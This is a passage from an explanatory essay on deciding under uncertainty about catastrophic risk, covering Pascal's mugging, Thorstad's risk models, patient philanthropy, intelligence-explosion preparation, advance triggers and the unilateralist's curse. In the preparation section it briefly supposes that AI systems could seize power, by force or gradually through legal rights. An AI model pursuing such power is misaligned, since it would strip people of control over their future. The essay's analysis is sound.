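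- *Nobody has proved that it will happen, so the probability is zero.* Some doctors reasoned this way early in 2020, when they said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%. He also said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This can't be a general rule, though it may work for a statement in a language one can't read. For example, if aliens came here for only one purpose, it might be to kill us, to trade with us or to study us, and those three probabilities can't all be 50% because they would add up to 150%.

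Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small, but we still need to estimate its probability. If a precaution is justified at a probability of 1% or more, anyone who turns it down is acting as though the probability were lower than that, even if she won't name a figure. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, she can use the average, 10%.

A commenter on another reply to Cowen, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, objected that Cowen uses the difficulty of predicting a technology's long-term effects to dismiss technical arguments about its immediate ones. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted how nuclear power would change society, but an engineer could have warned that a particular reactor design might melt down. This is a good answer to Cowen's analogy with printing, but only if the warnings about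 AI are technical arguments of that kind, which Cowen doubts.

Alexander didn't answer Cowen's best argument, which is that people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. Cowen imagined someone asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He replied that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. If Americans hold back on AI, they may lose its help with other existential risks and see China build it first.

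Under the cost-loss rule, this means comparing the total risk with and without a precaution. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7%, but raise the chance of other catastrophes from 4% to 6%. The pause would reduce the total risk by 1 percentage point rather than 3, and someone who fully accepted the 10% could still think the pause unjustified. But nobody can make this comparison while being radically agnostic. Cowen himself predicted that the good effects would considerably outweigh the bad, just after saying that nobody is good at forecasting the consequences of a radical technology.

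The two men disagree less about what to do than their tone suggests. Cowen supports work on making AI safe and has helped to fund it. This work requires little compared with what is at stake, so even a low probability of disaster justifies it. They disagree mainly about slowing AI down, which would mean giving up far more. In a podcast conversation he shared on his blog, Cowen argued that worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). His objection about freedom concerns the harm a precaution does, so it can be sound even if the danger is substantial.

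### The precautionary principle

Some governments and campaigners want a rule for acting when the science is unsettled, such as the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. This fits the cost-loss rule, since a probability can exceed C/L while it is still well below 100%.

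Stronger versions of the precautionary principle hold that if an activity might cause serious harm, people shouldn't go ahead until someone has shown it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected, most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, that this forbids every course of action, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. The strong principle would forbid building advanced AI, because it might kill everyone, and also forbid stopping, because AI might have prevented a plague.

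Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others. They pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, and they are more alert to losing what they have than to missing a possible gain.

Defending Earth against asteroids is a precaution that might backfire. Stockpiling food would help people survive an impact, but preventing a large one would take technology that can change an asteroid's path. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *High risk, low reward* that leading writers on existential risk think developing this technology would be a bad idea. People would probably also use it for mining and war, and could then be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Large impacts are very rare, so even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the protection.

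Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that considers only one side's risks, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. He accepts a narrower principle, which is to guard against the worst outcome when a danger is catastrophic and nobody can give its probability, as long as people also consider the precaution's downsides. Many precautions, such as the family's $100 of supplies, carry hardly any risk of their own.

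### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero. If L is large enough, the rule therefore supports a costly precaution against a danger that almost certainly isn't real.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) makes multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs look ridiculous. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day with much more money. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger offers, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days of life. On average, that is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days in return for one. Pascal can find no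 flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Nearly everyone thinks Pascal should have kept his wallet, but it is hard to explain why without creating problems in other cases. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

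Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles with tiny chances of huge payoffs must have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes allows a person to refuse an increase of any size in the payoff to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of getting it. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

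| Way to deal with the mugger | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Pay him | Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs every finite good |
| Put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be | How much it matters to help people here depends on how much good there is in distant galaxies |
| Ignore very small probabilities | The result depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes |
| Lower the probability as the promised reward grows | One may reject good evidence that the stakes really are vast |
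| Deny that "better than" carries over from one pair to the next | A series of trades can end badly even though each was an improvement |

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, would accept such bets if the probabilities were right. He defends what he calls fanaticism, the claim that for any tiny probability and any certain good outcome, some better outcome would be worth more even at that probability. In his example, a person can give $2,000 either for mosquito nets that will certainly save one life or for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. If we multiply values by probabilities, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

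Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in a million chance. He also thinks rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. For instance, if value has an upper limit, how much it matters to save people today may depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), he defended this argument against later critics.

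The most popular solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the French naturalist Buffon later suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about.

Beckstead and Thomas show why a simple rule of ignoring probabilities below some threshold fails. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. A person who lists them separately would ignore them all. The rule also fails for repeated risks. If the chance of dying on a car journey is 1 in 5 million, someone who ignores it will never wear a seat belt, even though the risk adds up to about 1% over 50,000 journeys.

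Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at the top and bottom of the range, except to break ties. This avoids the problem with dividing outcomes, but the choice still depends absurdly on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a probability slightly above it of saving one life beats a probability slightly below it of saving a billion.

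Pascal has easier ways to justify keeping his wallet. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises him to allow for mistakes in estimating his expected gains. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶ from one of 1 in 10²⁰, and at the lower probability the mugger's offer would be a bad one. Pascal could also suppose that some other magical being rewards people who refuse muggers. If he has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's reward, the two possibilities cancel out and he has no reason to hand over his wallet.

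Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes Robin Hanson's "leverage penalty", which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to how much one person could affect if it were true. This defeats the mugger's argument, but Yudkowsky objected that it could also penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. In his story, a man makes an extreme version of this mistake by rejecting measurements of dark energy.

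### Which real claims are like the mugger's

Many real claims about catastrophe involve much larger probabilities than these. Thorstad lists several estimates: Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of civilisation collapsing by then at 50%, and the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes was 19%. People who attend such conferences are probably more worried than most, but even a tenth of Ord's figure would be nearly 2%, or more than 150 times Buffon's threshold. Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction, and a similar figure given in early February 2020 for a Covid-19 pandemic, were also ordinary in size. One can apply the cost-loss rule to all of these risks without taking a side on fanaticism.

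Wilkinson's positronium research resembles the mugger's offer. So would the claim that we live at the most influential time ever, if we kept MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion and had no evidence. MacAskill ended up at 0.1 to 1%, which is high enough to justify modest precautions. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a free pint. The dialogue relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action could change it. The danger to humanity in this story may be quite likely, but the request is a mugging because the chance that buying the pint would help is tiny.

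This also worries people who give money to prevent a likely catastrophe, since one donation will almost certainly make no difference. It helps to look at the whole programme first. Suppose 100,000 people give $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented one child's death for every $3,710, so the same money might save about 27,000 children. To save as many people on average, the programme would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by about 1 in 300,000.

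Each donor changes the risk by 1 in 30 billion. But the comparison counts only people already alive, and either choice saves about a quarter of a life per donor on average. This isn't a Pascal's mugging, because the stakes aren't inflated to make up for a tiny probability. The difficulty is practical, because nobody can measure even the combined effect of 1 in 300,000. Donors have to judge whether the programme is doing something that would plausibly help, such as detecting new diseases sooner.

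### High risk and the value of the future

Many people argue that preventing extinction is astronomically important because of all the future lives it would save, and they often add that the risk is high. Thorstad argues that a high risk usually weakens this case, because if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long whatever we do now.

He begins with a simple model from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, and humanity has the same probability r of dying out in each century. The expected value of the future is then

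v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4 centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Now suppose we can reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is

f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth half a century if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

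Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. Suppose each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. At a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half the value of the present century, compared with 50 times its value if the risk is 0.2%. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to other patterns of growth and to risks that vary over time.

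The result changes if the danger will soon pass, as in Sagan's time of perils. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century at first and later falls to 0.1%:

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the reduction, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
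| 50 centuries | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, and she can expect a long and happy life afterwards, she should put a lot of effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

So a pessimist who wants to claim astronomical value has to explain why the risk will fall steeply and fairly soon. Thorstad doubts that anyone has. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology may be more dangerous still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by that much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and further consumption benefits them less. Thorstad thinks this is among the best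 arguments, but replies that the worst risks come more from technology than from consumption, and that each country tends to leave such spending to others. He doesn't address the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

But even a small chance that the danger will pass can make reducing risk now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts only two centuries, and that otherwise the risk is 20% in every century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger passes and 0.1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to last. If the chance that the danger passes is only 1%, the same cut is worth about a quarter of a century.

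Thorstad's argument also doesn't weaken the case for protecting people alive today. Cutting this century's risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save 160 million of them on average, even if humanity had no chance of surviving the next.

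## Choosing between acting now and waiting

Under the cost-loss rule, people either take a precaution now or never take it. Often they can also wait, and save their money or learn more before they decide. Waiting amounts to doing nothing if a storm is due tonight, but if the claim concerns the next hundred years, waiting may be the best choice, or people may lose their only chance to act.

### The case for saving

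MacAskill's argument for waiting begins with compound interest. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of the economy rises about sevenfold in that time. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live loses very little by waiting two centuries, because civilisation could last for billions of years.

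But if there is a 1% chance each year that theft, war, a change in the law or human extinction will wipe out the fund, its expected growth over 200 years falls from 17,000-fold to about 2,300-fold. If the chance is 5% a year, the losses slightly outweigh the interest, and the fund ends up on average at 0.6 times its original size. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* adds that future people may be so rich, or have solved so many of their problems, that the gift does little for them.

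Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied how much donors should spend now and how much they should invest. As MacAskill describes Trammell's basic model, the good a donor can expect to do at a given time depends on how much she spends, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and how good the opportunities are at that time, which is what MacAskill calls influentialness. Returns diminish because people fund the best projects first. If the good done rises with the square root of spending, 17,000 times as much money does about 130 times as much good.

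In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), Trammell gives the formula for a household that pays for its own consumption out of a fixed budget. The same mathematics applies to a donor who is the only funder of a cause. Each year, she should spend a fraction α of whatever is left:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the interest rate, γ measures how quickly returns diminish as spending increases, and δ is the rate at which we discount later benefits. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, γ is 1 and the formula reduces to α = δ.

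MacAskill points out that the yearly chance of extinction or value lock-in belongs in δ. So a donor who otherwise cares equally about all times should spend 0.1% of her fund a year if she sees a 0.1% yearly chance of such an event, and 5% if she sees a 5% chance. The higher rate is fifty times as fast but still leaves most of the money invested. This assumes opportunities are equally good every year. She should spend faster if she expects much better opportunities in the next decade than in any later one.

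If α is zero or negative, there is no best plan, because postponing more of the spending would improve any plan. A fund that kept postponing would never help anyone. MacAskill doesn't think his argument implies waiting forever. He expects learning to slow down eventually, and every generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve, so at some point the losses from waiting will exceed the gains.

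The right choice also depends on what other donors are doing. Trammell finds that when patient and impatient donors support the same cause, in the simplest cases the impatient donors pay for everything at first and the patient donors take over later. He cites a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Of the 377 who answered a question about how they value later benefits, 44% cared equally about benefits at all times, while 10% discounted later benefits by 5% a year or more. A patient donor may do more good by saving if impatient donors are already spending heavily on a cause, but money spent now may do the most good if everyone is waiting for someone else to start.

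### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's other reason for waiting is an inductive argument that doesn't depend on the low prior from his base-rate argument. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He didn't know about most of the natural dangers to humanity, and couldn't have done anything about them if he had. He probably also approved of slavery and torture. MacAskill thinks this man should have passed his money on to us instead of trying to do good with it himself.

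He thinks the same was true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. For example, nobody had described nuclear winter before the 1980s. Since knowledge has grown and should keep growing, he expects future generations to use resources better than we can. We still don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, or how well civilisation would recover from a disaster. If we are badly wrong about morality, even our well-meant efforts may be doing harm.

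Mogensen's main objection is that MacAskill doesn't clearly distinguish spending from investing. The distinction matters because influentialness measures only the good that people can do by spending. MacAskill counts winning people over to impartial altruism as investing. Yet he also suggests that people in 1600 may have had a good opportunity to influence the future by shaping lasting values, and he seems to count that as spending.

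It can be hard to tell whether a donor has spent her money or invested it. Suppose she pays for a student to train as a virologist, and the student helps to stop a pandemic twenty years later. If we use the natural definition of investing, which is using resources for the sake of the distant future, then everything a longtermist does to prevent extinction is investing, and she has no choice to make between investing and spending.

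Mogensen also argues that MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. Even if spending does more good now than it did in the past, the good done by investing may have grown just as much, so we have to compare spending today with investing today to decide what to do.

MacAskill partly answers this. If $1,000 did one unit of good in 1900 and does four now, anyone in 1900 who could have kept the money safe until now should have saved it. Spending and investing could have been equally good all along only if savings lost much of their value, perhaps because heirs wasted them. Many heirs do waste money, so the strength of the inductive argument depends on how reliably money reaches people who will use it well.

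We also have little evidence that influence has been rising for long. MacAskill compares the present with a few earlier dates, but says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200. Mogensen adds that by MacAskill's own rule for setting priors, it would be surprising if we had more influence than everyone before us. Even if the trend is real, we can't use it to predict when influence will peak. If this is the time of perils, influence should rise until the danger is greatest and then fall. People living just before the peak would see the same rising trend as people living long before it.

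### How much delay learning is worth

The inductive argument does show that learning has value. MacAskill measures the value of information as the expected result of choosing after learning more, minus the expected result of choosing now. Suppose a donor has a 60% chance of picking the right project, and that the right project is worth 1 unit of good and the wrong one nothing. If new evidence would raise her chance to 80%, it is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 units, and she should be willing to give up any smaller amount of good to get that evidence. For the same reason, she should hand the money to someone who has an 80% chance of choosing correctly.

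Better projects may also turn up later. Suppose her best project today is worth 1 unit, and someone in the future has an even chance of finding one worth 2 units and will otherwise find one worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, so she should pass the money on. If the chance of finding the better project is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and she should spend the money herself.

In the 60% and 80% example, the right choice is worth as much later as now. If a share *s* of its value is left by the time she has learned more, waiting is better only if 0.8 × *s* is more than 0.6, so *s* has to be above 75%. If the opportunity has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, *s* falls below 75% after six years.

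The gain from waiting to learn more shrinks much faster when the danger keeps doubling. Suppose an invasive weed covers 10 hectares of a 100-hectare lake, doubles its area every month, and permanently destroys the native plants wherever it grows. The council can afford only one treatment. It has a 60% chance of picking the one that works, and a test would raise this to 80%. If it picks the wrong one, the weed will cover the whole lake.

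| When the council treats the lake | Hectares still clear | Chance of the right treatment | Average hectares saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 60% | 54 |
| After a one-month test | 80 | 80% | 64 |
| After a two-month test | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| After a three-month test | 20 | 80% | 16 |

The best time to study a danger that keeps doubling is while it still looks too small to worry about. On average, a one-month test saves 10 more hectares than treating the lake now, but a two-month test saves 6 fewer. If the council had noticed the weed when it covered only 1 hectare, it could have tested for four months and still saved more than by treating the lake immediately.

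The council has a reason to hurry because the weed does permanent damage, but it also has a reason to wait if the treatment would permanently poison the fish. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more, they have an extra reason to put off a step they can't undo, such as flooding a valley to build a dam.

Acting can also be the quickest way to learn. Suppose the council can afford both treatments, knows that one of them works, and can see within a month whether the first has succeeded. If it starts at once with the treatment more likely to work, it has a 60% chance of saving 90 hectares and otherwise saves 80. The average is 86 hectares, which is better than with any of the tests.

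### Karnofsky's call to vigilance

Karnofsky ended his "most important century" series with advice for people who accept the claim but don't know what to do about it. He refused to finish with a call to action, as writers who want attention for a neglected problem usually do, because there were too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm. He thought a few actions were robustly helpful.

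Karnofsky describes his own attitude as "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance". He thinks it makes sense to cheer and go for it on hearing that a start-up could become a billion-dollar company, but that someone who hears this could be the most important century should feel slightly sick and sit down to think. He compares humanity to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who don't know why they are moving so fast or what comes next.

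He therefore asks readers to take whatever robustly good actions they can today, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time comes, rather than rushing to "do something" and then moving on. He suggests learning about AI, science and technology more generally, and relevant areas of policy and national security. He also suggests looking for chances to move into more relevant careers and getting to know other people interested in these subjects. He thought the effective altruism community was the best place to meet them.

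He also asked them to fill in a short form about their skills and interests. In his job he often needed to find a particular kind of person, and he expected this need to grow.

Waiting makes sense for someone who is likely to choose much better after a few years of learning, as long as the opportunity lasts that long. Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts suggested that it probably would. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

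But vigilance can become an excuse for doing nothing. Someone who reads about AI every evening for ten years may be preparing or may just be putting off a decision, and she may not know which. Karnofsky doesn't say how to tell whether an action is robustly good or when the time to act has come. A reader who filled in his form in 2021 and did nothing else could have felt vigilant for almost three years before he added a note, in June 2024, recommending a census run by 80,000 Hours, which he said was more up to date and more likely to be actively used.

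### How the authors have changed their advice

MacAskill now puts much more weight on acting soon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people should start preparing for a period in which AI takes over much of research and greatly speeds it up. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century, may well begin within a decade, and could fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten.

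To show what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

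MacAskill's inductive argument has a short-term version, which is that people should leave these problems to future AI systems because those systems will know more. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, there is limited benefit in spending more on searching for them by hand today. But they give several cases in which waiting would be a mistake:

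- The problem may arrive before any AI can solve it. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power.
- People may be setting rules now that will last. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Some work takes years however clever the available advice is, such as negotiating treaties or training officials.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

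They also argue that people shouldn't wait until they are certain, because much of this preparation would waste few resources if it turned out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts.

MacAskill gave at least part of his reason for changing his mind in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said he had "really changed [his] view on AI timelines" and pointed to recent progress in AI. Shorter timelines leave much less time to use what later people learn, though they don't refute his argument that later people will know more. Money also can't grow 17,000-fold in ten years. If progress in AI stalls, the case for saving becomes stronger again. He has continued to work on preparation. *William MacAskill*, his page at Forethought, the research organisation where he works, lists an article on concrete projects that he and Moorhouse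 published in March 2026.

Karnofsky's advice has also become more specific. In 2023 he published separate suggestions for AI companies, governments and job seekers. In 2024 he wrote about "if-then commitments", in which a company promises particular safeguards if its AI shows a particular dangerous ability. He hasn't necessarily changed his mind, since he had always told readers to act once they could see what would help.

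### Recognising robustly good actions

One way to test an action is to list the main views a reasonable person might hold, including the view that the claim is false, and work out what the action would do if each were true. Many actions that look safe fail this test because they reduce one danger but increase another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that combining rival AI projects into one might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also give a few people too much power. They say legal rights for AI systems might give those systems less reason to seize power by force, but some rights could make it easier for them to take over gradually. They also suggest starting the period of rapid progress earlier, so that change is less sudden at its peak. Someone who thinks safety research needs every available year would strongly disagree.

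Some of their other proposals are better because they would be useful even if AI progress slowed down. Governments could raise salaries to attract technical experts and train civil servants to use AI tools securely.

It is reasonable to ask that an action help on most plausible views, and that any harm it does on the others be small and repairable. If we required that an action carry no risk of harm, we could do nothing, since even a first-aid course might make someone overconfident. We should also ask what would happen if many people did the same thing. A family that buys an extra week's food is better prepared, but the shops would run out if a whole city did so on the same afternoon.

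Most of Karnofsky's suggestions pass this test. Learning about technology and policy helps in many jobs, and so does a career move that builds widely useful skills. His advice to join a community is less clearly safe. Joining may help people find work, but members who rely on the same few writers will tend to repeat those writers' mistakes. Someone who joins should stay in touch with informed critics.

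### Writing triggers in advance

A trigger is a statement, written in advance, of what event will lead to what action. Russell Alexander asked for one in 1976 when he wanted to know at what point the government would stop and stockpile its swine flu vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree on a trigger for the start of the intelligence explosion, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, people may never agree that anything serious is happening if each advance is modest.

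The example of AI automating half of a laboratory's labour would still need a clear measure. If AI wrote most of the code but people chose nearly all of the experiments, observers could honestly disagree about whether AI had reached half.

The cost-loss rule helps decide how much evidence a trigger should require. In an earlier example, a warning sign raised a woman's estimate from 20% to 43%. If she thinks retraining for a new job is worthwhile only above 50%, one sign isn't enough. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise her estimate to 69%, so she should retrain if both appear.

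A trigger for a doubling danger also has to leave time for the response. Suppose a hospital has 40 intensive care beds, the number of patients who need them doubles every week, and opening more beds takes three weeks. The hospital has to start when it has

40 ÷ 2³ = 5 patients

If its figures are a week out of date, it has to start when they show two or three. Numbers this small can easily rise by chance, so the first step should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as asking retired nurses whether they could come back.

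A personal trigger should also include a date. A software engineer who is worried about AI might take an evening course in computer security now, since she could use it in many jobs. She could then write down that she will apply for a job in AI safety if independent tests find, by the end of next year, that AI systems can reliably finish projects that take her a month. If they don't, she will stay where she is and reconsider a year later. She could give a copy to a friend who will ask her about it on that date.

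She should also write down what would make her stop preparing, or she may carry on long after the reason has gone. If she later realises that the tests measure the wrong thing, she should change the trigger before she knows the results, because it is easy to find fault with a test when its result means leaving a comfortable job.

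## Limits to keep when the stakes seem very high

Someone who retrains for a danger that never comes bears most of the loss himself. But a person who believes humanity's survival is at stake may also consider lying, stealing or breaking a promise. Suppose he could steal $1 million and spend it on a project that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, so the theft seems justified. The same reasoning would seem to justify fraud, threats or violence, because almost any ordinary duty seems minor compared with 8,000 lives. People who are wrong about the danger can make the same calculation and feel the same pressure to act on it.

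High stakes increase the harm from mistakes as much as the benefits of success. Suppose the thief thinks his project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because a scandal would discredit everyone else working on the problem. On average he would save 800 lives. But if the true chances are 49% and 51%, he would cause 160 deaths on average. Nobody can estimate such chances to within six percentage points, so he would be accepting a certain harm to his victims without knowing whether the theft would lower or raise the risk. Supporters of forced sterilisation in the 1970s similarly accepted a certain harm for a benefit they had hardly checked.

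### When any one person can act

The danger grows when many people could each take the same step. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can start something that will affect all the others. If each follows her own judgement, someone will start it more often than is best, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

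*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) gives the example of five people who each decide whether to release a dangerous technology. Any one of them can release it, even if the other four think it is too dangerous. Suppose the release would do harm, and each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that none of *n* people makes this mistake is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

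| People who could act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Chance that a majority makes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than 1 in a million |

Each of the twenty people is as careful as the one person in the top row. The figures assume that they make their mistakes independently. If all twenty learned the subject from the same misleading book, so that either all of them make the mistake or none does, both chances are 10%.

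The EA Forum, a website for people in effective altruism, lists some examples of the unilateralist's curse. Someone might leak information about a weapon, or a single country might try to cool the whole planet. A decision of this kind brought rabbits to Australia. Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when he needed every physicist to keep the neutron results secret and one French team published them.

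Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the "winner's curse". The winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. Likewise, someone who finds that only she is willing to act should treat this as evidence against acting.

Suppose five people have studied an action that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. One of them thinks it is good. If she knows only her own judgement, she should be 90% sure she is right, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If she then learns that the other four independently judged it harmful, the odds become 729 to 1 against. She would learn less from their silence, because they may never have considered the question. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all agents as such, and someone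 who reasons this way does avoid much of it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the unilateralist's curse. The principle discourages people from acting alone when others could take the same action. People might follow it by using a group decision procedure, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to what the others believe.

But a principle of conformity would also silence people who are right. Suppose a chemical plant is leaking, and each of five engineers independently has a 10% chance of noticing. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the chance that someone does is 41%. If at least three have to notice the leak first, the chance is 0.9%. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a historical version of this objection, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience doesn't clearly support their principle. Freitas-Groff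 adds that people may already conform more than they would if they reasoned alone. If this habit cancels the curse, a deliberate policy of conforming would go too far.

The engineers and the five people with the dangerous technology need different rules because their mistakes have different consequences. If an engineer raises a false alarm, her colleagues can check the pipes and go back to work, but nobody can recall a virus after releasing it. So conformity makes the most sense for actions that are hard to undo and that affect people who haven't agreed to them, including publishing instructions for making the virus. A person whose colleagues disagree with her can still gather evidence, argue with them and refuse to take part.

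### Ethical rules for fallible people

Consulting others doesn't help if the whole group has talked itself into a crime. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues for keeping certain ethical rules even when breaking them seems to serve a great end.

He thinks evolution has given people a bias about power. They sincerely believe that they are more moral than the corrupt people in charge, but once they have power they use it for themselves, as their ancestors did, without having planned to. He describes such people as running on "corrupted hardware". They can't easily detect the fault by examining their own thoughts, because a biased judgement feels to them like a plain fact.

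This is why he words his rule so strangely. It forbids cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would reply that in their case it really does.

His evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument requires only that people convince themselves too easily. Suppose 1,000 people consider committing a serious crime for a great cause, and only one of them would do more good than harm. If that person and 5% of the others are convinced they should go ahead, then about 51 people feel sure, and all but one of them are wrong.

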